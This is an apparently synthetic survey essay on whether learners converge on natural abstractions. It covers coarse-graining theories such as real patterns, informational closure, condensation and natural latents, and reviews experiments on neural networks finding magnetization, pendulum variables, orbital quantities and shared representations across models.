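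Other summaries are more useful. Rule 184 is a simple model of cars on a one-lane road, and recording only how many cars are in each pair of cells still shows where the traffic jams are and how they move. For a 14-colour automaton that can also carry out any computation, the researchers found a four-label description that tracks three kinds of lasting structure. The figure of 240 is therefore good evidence that exact coarse descriptions are common, but much weaker evidence that informative ones are.

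The choice of description also determines which details are safe to discard. Under rule 146, changing one cell can alter the row indefinitely without ever affecting which blocks are full. Israeli and Goldenfeld conclude that "redundant" is a subjective term here, because it depends on what someone wants the coarse description to capture.

### Are patterns relative to an observer?

In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that a pattern exists in some data if the data can be described more briefly than by listing every element, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. His example is a picture of 900 dots that form five black bars, with some dots the wrong colour. A full list of the dots takes 900 bits. If a random 10% of the dots are wrong, specifying the errors takes about 420 bits, and describing the bars takes only a few more. If each dot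 has an even chance of being wrong, describing the bars saves nothing and there is no pattern.

By this criterion, a pattern's existence doesn't depend on an observer. The million pseudorandom bits contain a real pattern, because the generator and the seed describe them completely, even if nobody ever finds the seed. But an observer still has to choose which patterns to use. Dennett discusses Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional cellular automaton that also has gliders. A player can predict the board with little computation by following the gliders, at the risk of missing some debris in their path, or calculate every cell and be certain. Dennett thought it was up to the person making the prediction to decide how much accuracy to give up for speed, and that two people could follow different patterns in the same data without either being wrong.

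His criterion therefore supports claim (a), that a good short summary exists, but not (b), that it is unique. Finzi and colleagues in effect add a time limit to the criterion, so the pseudorandom bits contain a pattern for an observer with enough computing power but not for one with less. Patterns are then relative to computing power, but they aren't arbitrary, because whether a short enough description exists within a given time limit is still a fact about the data.

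### Objectivity without an observer's limits

Several theories try to identify the right summaries without referring to any particular observer. One proposal, which grew out of the argument about chaos, looks for insensitive functions, which barely depend on a few missing details. Most functions are extremely sensitive. Suppose a table assigns 0 or 1 to every string of a million bits, with each entry chosen by a coin toss. An observer who knows the whole table and all but 50 bits of a string must still consider 2⁵⁰ possible strings, and almost exactly half of them have a 1 in the table. On average, the observer has less than a million-billionth of a bit of information about the answer. The majority value of the bits is much less sensitive. If the million bits are fair coin tosses, then about 96% of the time the 50 missing bits couldn't change the majority even if they were all the same.

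Insensitivity explains well why energy and magnetization are useful to observers with imprecise data, but it doesn't help with limited computation. The seed is very insensitive to missing data, because 1,000 of the million output bits would almost certainly be enough to determine it, yet nobody can calculate it. Whether a string contains an odd or even number of 1s is easy to calculate, but a single missing bit makes it unknowable.

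Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, develop the idea of closure instead. They compare a self-contained level of a natural system to software. When a computer adds two numbers, the result depends on the numbers and not on what any particular electron is doing. In their terms, a coarse process Z is informationally closed if its own past predicts its future as well as the full microscopic past X does, or in symbols

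I(Z_past; Z_future) = I(X_past; Z_future).

This is provably equivalent to a form of causal closure, in which every microscopic difference that affects Z's future is already reflected in Z. If the description of the microscopic process is complete, someone who wants to control Z can work entirely at the level of Z.

Rosas and colleagues construct, for each level, the smallest machine that reproduces its statistics, so that they can set aside levels that are closed but useless, such as a series of coin tosses. The machine for pure noise has only one state, like the machine for a constant, so they count both levels as trivial. Two exact copies of a process have the same machine, so the copies count as one level. The remaining levels form a hierarchy that depends on the system's dynamics and not on anyone's goals.

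This is a gain in objectivity, but the definition uses mutual information and so assumes unlimited computing power. Suppose X is a running pseudorandom generator, including its seed, and Z is its output. After a few hundred bits, the output determines everything that follows, so Z is informationally closed. In practice, someone who can read the seed can easily predict the next bit, but someone who sees only the output can't. The hierarchy can also be hard to find. Five states can be grouped in 52 ways, and twenty in about 52 trillion, though Rosas and colleagues point to existing numerical methods that could help.

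### Notebooks and clerks

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation starts from how people look things up. *Condensation*, Abram Demski's review of the theory, describes an information desk with a set of notebooks. Each notebook has tags for the questions it helps answer, and a clerk who receives several questions at once must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to fetch as little text as possible.

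Suppose the answers to two questions take 100 pages each, and 60 of those pages are the same. If each answer has its own notebook, you have to read 100 pages for one question and 200 for both. If everything is in one notebook, you have to read 140 pages whether you want the answer to one question or both. The best arrangement puts the 60 shared pages in a notebook tagged for both questions and the other 40 pages of each answer in a separate notebook. You then read 100 pages for one question and 140 for both. The shared notebook corresponds to a latent variable.

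Eisenstat proved that if two people's notebook systems are both as efficient as possible for every set of questions, then each notebook, taken together with those that have all its tags and more, contains the same information in both systems. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, show that the uniqueness of natural latents is a special case of this result. Condensation is more general because it also handles information that only some of the parts share, as when clusters contain smaller clusters.

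The lowest possible cost often can't be achieved. A theorem exists for approximate cases, but *Research directions in condensation* lists random walks and near-critical Ising magnets among the examples that still need analysis. In a random walk, two people might divide the path at different points, so each variable in one person's system matches a small group of variables in the other's. *Condensation and relevance* adds that both people must start from the same "given variables", such as readings of the same instruments.

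The theory also doesn't count the clerk's thinking. Demski writes that it "completely ignores computational cost" and counts only retrieval. For the two pseudorandom halves, the ideal shared notebook contains the 128-bit seed, and the theory places no limit on the work needed to find the seed or write the notebook.

### What a mind can learn

One critic of Wentworth's work argues that it lacks a theory of learning. If many kinds of mind are supposed to arrive at the same abstractions, someone should show that they can do so with a realistic amount of data and computation. The critic would like a proof that assuming the world has natural abstractions makes learners efficient, and that they would lose this advantage if any important part of the assumption were missing.

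Another commenter thought the need for abstraction might follow from size alone, because no mind inside the world is big enough to simulate all of it. Wentworth answered that this shows only that minds need some kind of abstraction, not which kind.

Wentworth also rejected the critic's test. Different minds won't necessarily share a summary just because it is easy to learn. Even if models built from natural abstractions are too hard to learn in general, minds might still converge on some of the easier ones. Wentworth asked instead whether these abstractions are useful to a wide variety of minds, whatever their goals. Wentworth accepted that nobody had definitively answered this question, and expected measurements on trained neural networks to settle it before any proof did.

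Wentworth is right that being easy to learn is not enough. A program can easily learn to check whether a document has an odd number of letters, but few readers will want to know. The critic's demand for a summary that can be learned or calculated is still reasonable, because minds can't converge on a summary that none of them can work out. A theorem based on mutual information alone doesn't distinguish a temperature, which is easy to estimate, from the seed of a pseudorandom generator, which may be infeasible to recover.

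## Do learning machines find the variables that physicists use?

Physics is a good place to test whether different learners converge on the same summaries, because we already know which variables they ought to find. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, John Wentworth suggests training networks of several designs on data from real physical systems, working out what each one represents, and looking for what they have in common. He calls this area "wide open", but researchers have already run many partial versions of the experiment.

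### What a fair test needs

The networks should not have the physicists' variables built in. A network whose equations conserve energy by design is no evidence that learners discover energy for themselves. The networks should also differ in architecture, sensors and training data, because anything they share could explain why they agree.

A fair test also needs a measure of agreement that ignores relabelling. By the uniqueness theorem, two natural latents over the same parts determine each other, but the formula relating them can be complicated. Suppose one network stores a pendulum's angle x and speed y, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1, while another stores u = x + 10y³ and v = y. Both networks have the same information, since x = u − 10v³. Researchers often look for a variable in a network with a linear probe, which is the best-fitting weighted sum of the network's internal numbers.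 If x and y vary independently and evenly over their ranges, a linear probe on u and v accounts for only about 13% of the variation in x.

The theorems therefore predict a kind of agreement that a probe or a human reader could easily miss. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a similar pattern in practice, where separately trained networks tend to share semantic structure but use incompatible numerical coordinates. An engineer who joins half of one network to half of another therefore usually has to train an adapter between them.

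A measure of agreement can also be too loose. If two networks count as agreeing whenever some reversible formula converts one's variables into the other's, then almost all networks agree, because even a wide network with random connections usually preserves everything in its input. Natural latents avoid this problem by leaving out whatever the parts of a system do not share. An experimenter can guard against it by limiting the number of variables a network may keep, or by checking that trained networks agree more than untrained ones do.

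Two common measures fall between these extremes. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two networks arrange the same set of items, ignoring rotations and changes of overall scale. The mutual-nearest-neighbour score is the fraction of a given item's nearest neighbours, often the nearest ten, that the two networks share. It ignores exact distances. Neither measure would give the two pendulum networks a perfect score.

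### Magnets without labels

In 2016 the physicist Lei Wang applied principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to simulated arrangements of spins in the Ising magnet. The method finds the weighted sum of the spins that varies most from one arrangement to the next. Wang did not label the arrangements by temperature. That sum gave nearly equal weight to every spin, which makes it the magnetization.

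The exact solution of the model shows why. In a 40 by 40 sheet of spins at T = 2.0, where the majority is equally likely to point up or down, the magnetization accounts for about 83% of the variation in the spins. At T = 3.0 it accounts for less than 1%. A method that looks for the largest source of variation is almost certain to find the magnetization at the lower temperature, and the drop in its share roughly locates the phase transition.

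Juan Carrasquilla and Roger Melko trained a neural network with 100 hidden units on arrangements labeled as above or below the critical temperature. By comparing sheets of different sizes, they estimated the critical temperature as 2.266 ± 0.002 (the exact value is 2.269) and the exponent ν as 1.0 ± 0.2 (the exact value is 1). The labels already indicated roughly where the transition was, so the network's result on a triangular lattice is more impressive. Without retraining, it gave a critical temperature of 3.65 ± 0.01, compared with the exact value of 3.641. The network seemed to rely on the magnetization, which works on both lattices.

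Later work removed the need for correct labels. Evert van Nieuwenburg and colleagues labelled the data as if the transition lay at a guessed temperature, trained a network, and repeated this for many guesses. Apart from guesses so extreme that nearly all the labels were the same, the network did best when the guess was right. Sebastian Wetzel trained a network to compress each arrangement into a single number and reconstruct the arrangement from it. That number closely followed the magnetization.

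Several different methods therefore found the same variable, magnetization, some of them without labels. But magnetization is close to the easiest variable to learn, because it is a plain sum. By contrast, no weighted sum could show whether the number of loops around a doughnut is odd or even. The mutual-information method passed a harder test when it found the hidden height of a tiling.

### Counting variables from video

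In 2022, Boyuan Chen, Hod Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University went further by starting from video, without telling the computer what the objects were or which quantities to measure. They trained a network to compress the current frames into an internal description and predict the next frames from it. They then estimated how many independent numbers are needed to specify this description.

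One can estimate the number of variables by counting neighbours. If points lie along a line, doubling the search distance roughly doubles the number of neighbours within it. On a surface, the number grows fourfold, and in four dimensions, sixteenfold. Finally, the team trained a second network to compress the description to the estimated number of variables.

The best-known test was a double pendulum, in which one arm swings from the end of another. Physicists describe it with four numbers, the two angles and the speeds at which they change. The program's estimate from video was about 4.7. Of four variables that the program produced, two loosely matched the angles of the arms, and the team could not interpret the other two. Restarting the program gave different variables but the same number. For films of a lava lamp and a fire, where nobody knows the right answer, the estimates were about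 8 and 24.

The uniqueness theorem would lead us to expect this. A smooth, reversible relabelling can mix angles and speeds in endless ways without changing how many independent numbers there are. The count is therefore a better candidate for a feature of the pendulum than any particular variable. The program's four variables may well hold all the information about the pendulum's state, but in a form that people can't easily read.

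The four variables summarize the double pendulum for short forecasts. The pendulum is chaotic when it swings widely, so a small error in any of the four soon ruins a prediction of where the arms will be. Without friction, only the energy would still be useful for a distant forecast. A program that had to predict frames several minutes ahead might therefore find fewer variables for the same pendulum.

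### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict very well without learning the variables a physicist would expect. For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict each planet's next position, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on solar systems it had not seen.

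The team then tested how the network extrapolated by retraining it on small sets of new tasks whose answers depended only on the Newtonian state (the masses, relative positions and relative velocities). A network that already organised orbits by this state should make similar predictions for orbits in similar states. This one often made different predictions for similar states and similar predictions for different states.

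They also retrained the network to predict gravitational force. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. A program that searched for a formula to fit the network's predictions found a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. In one formula, the force depended on the mass of one body and not on the distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when it was applied to a learner that was given the true state.

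Vafa and colleagues found a related pattern in the board game Othello. Their networks chose legal moves about 90% of the time. When the team retrained one network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had exactly the right set of legal moves. The networks tended to group boards that allowed the same next moves. That grouping suits the task they were trained on, but it isn't closed, because two boards with the same legal moves now can have different legal moves a turn later.

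The Othello test handles relabelling well, since it depends only on whether two games have led to the same board. The orbit test handles it less well, because its small tasks used linear functions of Newton's variables. Those would be hard for a network that stored the same information in a tangled form, like the pendulum network that stores x + 10y³. Poor results on these tasks could mean that the network lacked the state or that it stored the state in such a form. The inconsistent force laws are harder to explain this way, because they show that the network failed to apply one rule across samples.

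### Kepler's variables and Newton's

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own arbitrary label, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. A linear probe of the labels accounted for only 86% of the variation in position. Liu and colleagues instead supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. They also simplified the problem to one planet orbiting a fixed sun.

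They then varied how many past positions they gave the network. When it received only the two latest, a linear probe could read off the force with an R² of 0.999, where 1 means the probe accounts for all the variation. When it received 100, that figure fell to about 0.9, but a probe could read off the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of 0.998. They call the first kind of network Newtonian and the second Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who discovered that planets move in ellipses. The Keplerian networks made better predictions.

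From the point of view of natural abstractions, Liu and colleagues seem too harsh in treating the Keplerian networks as curve-fitters that had missed the physics. Suppose a planet passes closest to the sun at a distance of 1 and a speed of 1.2, in units where the sun's pull at that distance is also 1. Half an orbit later, it is at a distance of 2.57 with a speed of 0.47. The force on it has changed, but its energy and its ellipse have not. The length of the ellipse depends only on the energy, and another conserved quantity, the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, gives its shape and direction. The Keplerian networks had therefore come to represent conserved quantities, which, according to the physical argument, are the kind that survive over long distances. The ellipse is also redundant, because any long enough stretch of the orbit is enough to work it out.

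For a single planet and a known sun, the two descriptions contain the same information. You can calculate the planet's position and velocity from its ellipse, its place on the ellipse and its direction of travel, and vice versa. The force also contains the same information as the position, since its direction shows where the sun is and its strength gives the distance. Both kinds of network could therefore have found the same state and differed only in which quantities a linear probe could read.

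Newton's law matters because it still applies when the sun's mass changes or a third body disturbs the orbit. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would handle such unfamiliar cases better. The idea of natural latents does little to explain this advantage, because it leaves the form of the laws open. The experiment also shows how much the variables depend on the learner. The researchers switched the network from one set of variables to the other by changing the length of its memory, while the planet's motion stayed the same.

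### Models of molecules and materials

Larger networks that predict how molecules, crystals and proteins behave offer a more demanding test, because they have many designs and learn from several kinds of data. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared 59 of them. Some received molecules as strings of letters and symbols, others received the three-dimensional positions of atoms, and a few were ordinary language models.

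The models' representations were similar across these formats. For small molecules, some models that read strings were more similar to models that used atomic positions than any language model was to a vision model in the original study. Among models of materials, those that predicted energy more accurately were more similar to the best model. The team also estimated how many independent numbers each representation used, much as the Columbia team had done for the pendulum. The estimates were about 5 for small molecules and about 10 for a varied collection of materials, with fairly little variation between architectures.

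Shared training data can explain some of this agreement without any convergence on physics. Many of the models, including the best one, had trained on the same collection of simulated materials. On materials like those in the training data, two models with different architectures and the same training set were more alike than two with the same architecture and different training sets. Most of the training data also came from closely related approximate methods of solving the equations of quantum mechanics, so the models could share the errors of those methods.

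Agreement didn't guarantee accuracy either. When the team gave the materials models large molecules unlike anything in their training, nearly all of them did badly, yet their representations became more alike on measures that compared the whole set of molecules. They had all lost much the same information. On these molecules, the models grouped by architecture instead of by training data. Edamadaka and colleagues conclude that current models do not yet encode a truly universal structure. MACE-OFF was an exception to the trend among accurate models. It predicted the energies of small molecules very well, but its representation was unlike those of the other good models. It did worse than one of them on a broader set of molecules, which suggests that a narrow task can have more good solutions than a broad one.

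### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The best-known claim of this kind is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It states that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we see are shadows of ideal forms. Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and checked whether pictures that vision models treated as similar had captions that language models treated as similar. The match was closer for more capable language models.

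The Platonic hypothesis resembles claim (c), that capable observers will use the same summary, but is stronger. A natural latent need only be one part of what each network stores, and each network may label it differently. The Platonic hypothesis concerns the whole representation, including how similar each item is to every other.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that part of the apparent trend came from how researchers measured it. Raw CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated networks, and the score rises with the number of internal values in each layer. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both effects, the team repeatedly shuffled the captions among the pictures and counted only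 agreement beyond what the shuffled pairs produced.

The correction lowered the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) objected that the two measures differ both in scale and in whether distances count. They linked all the items into a single tree with the shortest possible total length and checked which links two models shared. This large-scale structure also converged, but agreement weakened at every scale once the distances had to match too. Since a relabelling can stretch distances, this is roughly what one would expect if networks shared information but not a format.

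A harder version of the test posed a more serious challenge. With only 1,024 pictures, two networks may agree on the nearest neighbour of a car because there are few other cars. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million. The overlap between the ten nearest neighbours in a vision model and a language model fell from 13.5% to 0.8%. That is still far above chance, but pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 35% to 62% in the larger collection. The vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while the language model picked a caption about the same make of car.

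When the team compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items, agreement between vision and language stayed steady as the collection grew. The networks therefore agreed on broad categories but not on finer distinctions. The upward trend that Huh and colleagues reported also levelled off for recent language models when the team measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge.

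We should expect much of this if natural latents exist. A variable that is redundant between a picture and its caption can contain only information found in both, and a short caption rarely mentions the angle of the car. Longer captions should therefore improve agreement, and they did, but only up to 100 to 250 words. Even with much longer captions, vision and language models agreed only 51% to 58% as well as vision models agreed with one another when ranking pairs of pictures by similarity. Koepke and colleagues infer that each kind of model organises fine detail in its own way. Their results are strong evidence against convergence on one complete representation, but weaker evidence against shared natural latents, because two networks can both encode a car's make and pose but weight them very differently when ranking pictures by similarity.

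### Shared data or a shared world?

Critics of these hypotheses offer a more ordinary explanation for the remaining agreement. People took the photographs and wrote the text, so both record what people notice and find worth recording. Cameras capture light that human eyes can see, and most pictures show objects of roughly human size. The networks also all tend toward simple, smooth solutions. On this account, a network trained on galaxies or quantum simulations might learn concepts that a network trained on household photographs lacks, and adding more human data would not remove the bias.

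*Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) defends convergence but grants that training data cannot be completely independent at the scale of modern models, and that separating shared data from shared structure in the world "remains an open question". Shared data need not explain all of the convergence, though. People photograph cars partly because cars exist and hold together as objects, so human data also carries information about the world.

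Comparing untrained networks gives a rough idea of how much architecture contributes to the similarity between models. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models on 800 reasoning problems and found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained models but only 0.612 between trained ones. This difference may not mean that training makes models less alike, because they used raw CKA with fewer problems than a typical layer has internal values, and Gröger and colleagues found that scores are inflated under those conditions. *Displacement Geometry* used a different measure and found almost no similarity between untrained networks. The contribution of architecture remains uncertain, and raw similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline.

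Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, combined different vision networks with the same kind of predictor and trained each combination to forecast what would happen in simulated tasks, such as pushing a block or moving a rope. Early in training, the predictors usually became less alike than the vision networks were, but their similarity often rose again later. In several tasks, the predictors became less like their own vision networks while becoming more like one another. Learning the same dynamics seems to have made the predictors more alike, since the vision networks' training on photographs taken by people can't easily explain this pattern.

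One vision network, a ResNet, did not fit this pattern. ResNets are an older design that builds up an image from small overlapping patches, while the other networks were transformers. The predictor that used the ResNet stayed unlike the rest. It planned much worse in most tasks, which might have explained the difference, but in one maze it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the systems that agreed most closely with the reference model. In that maze, systems performed about equally well without sharing a representation. Li and colleagues conclude that architecture strongly limits convergence.

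An artificial example separates the world from the data most clearly. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used the real coordinates of 5,075 cities as a miniature world. Park hid the coordinates from the networks and gave them only code numbers for the cities and the answers to geometric questions, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. Two networks could therefore be trained on entirely different questions about the same map.

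Networks that learned a single task arranged the cities very differently. Training on distances produced thread-like shapes, for example, while training on angles produced a curved sheet. A linear probe could still recover the coordinates from most of them, so the networks often had the same information in different forms. When networks learned two or three tasks each, their arrangements became much more alike, with CKA reaching about 0.85 in the later layers even for pairs that had no task in common. A network trained on all seven tasks produced a recognisable map of the world without a probe.

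The networks' agreement in this case can't come from having seen the same answers, so the shared map is a good explanation for it. The agreement also supports Huh and colleagues' suggestion that fewer representations suit many tasks than suit one. But every network in the experiment had the same architecture, and Park chose tasks that all depended on the coordinates. The result is evidence that a common world can produce common variables when learners are trained on several tasks about it, but it doesn't show what would happen with learners of very different designs.

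Theory supports a similar conditional claim. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites proofs that networks will have matching representations if they find the best possible solution to certain training problems and a suitable process generated the data. It adds that the range of settings where representations converge is not fully known. Real training may not reach the best solution, and because nobody chooses the process that generates real-world data, that process may not be suitable.

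None of these experiments varies the architecture, the sensors and the data together while keeping the physical system the same. A double pendulum would be simple enough for a first attempt. One network could learn from video, another from motion sensors on the arms, and a third from the changing forces on the pivot. Each would have a different architecture and recordings of different swings. If all three kept four variables, and a simple formula fitted on some swings could translate between the three sets of variables on new swings, neither human captions nor a shared camera could explain the match.
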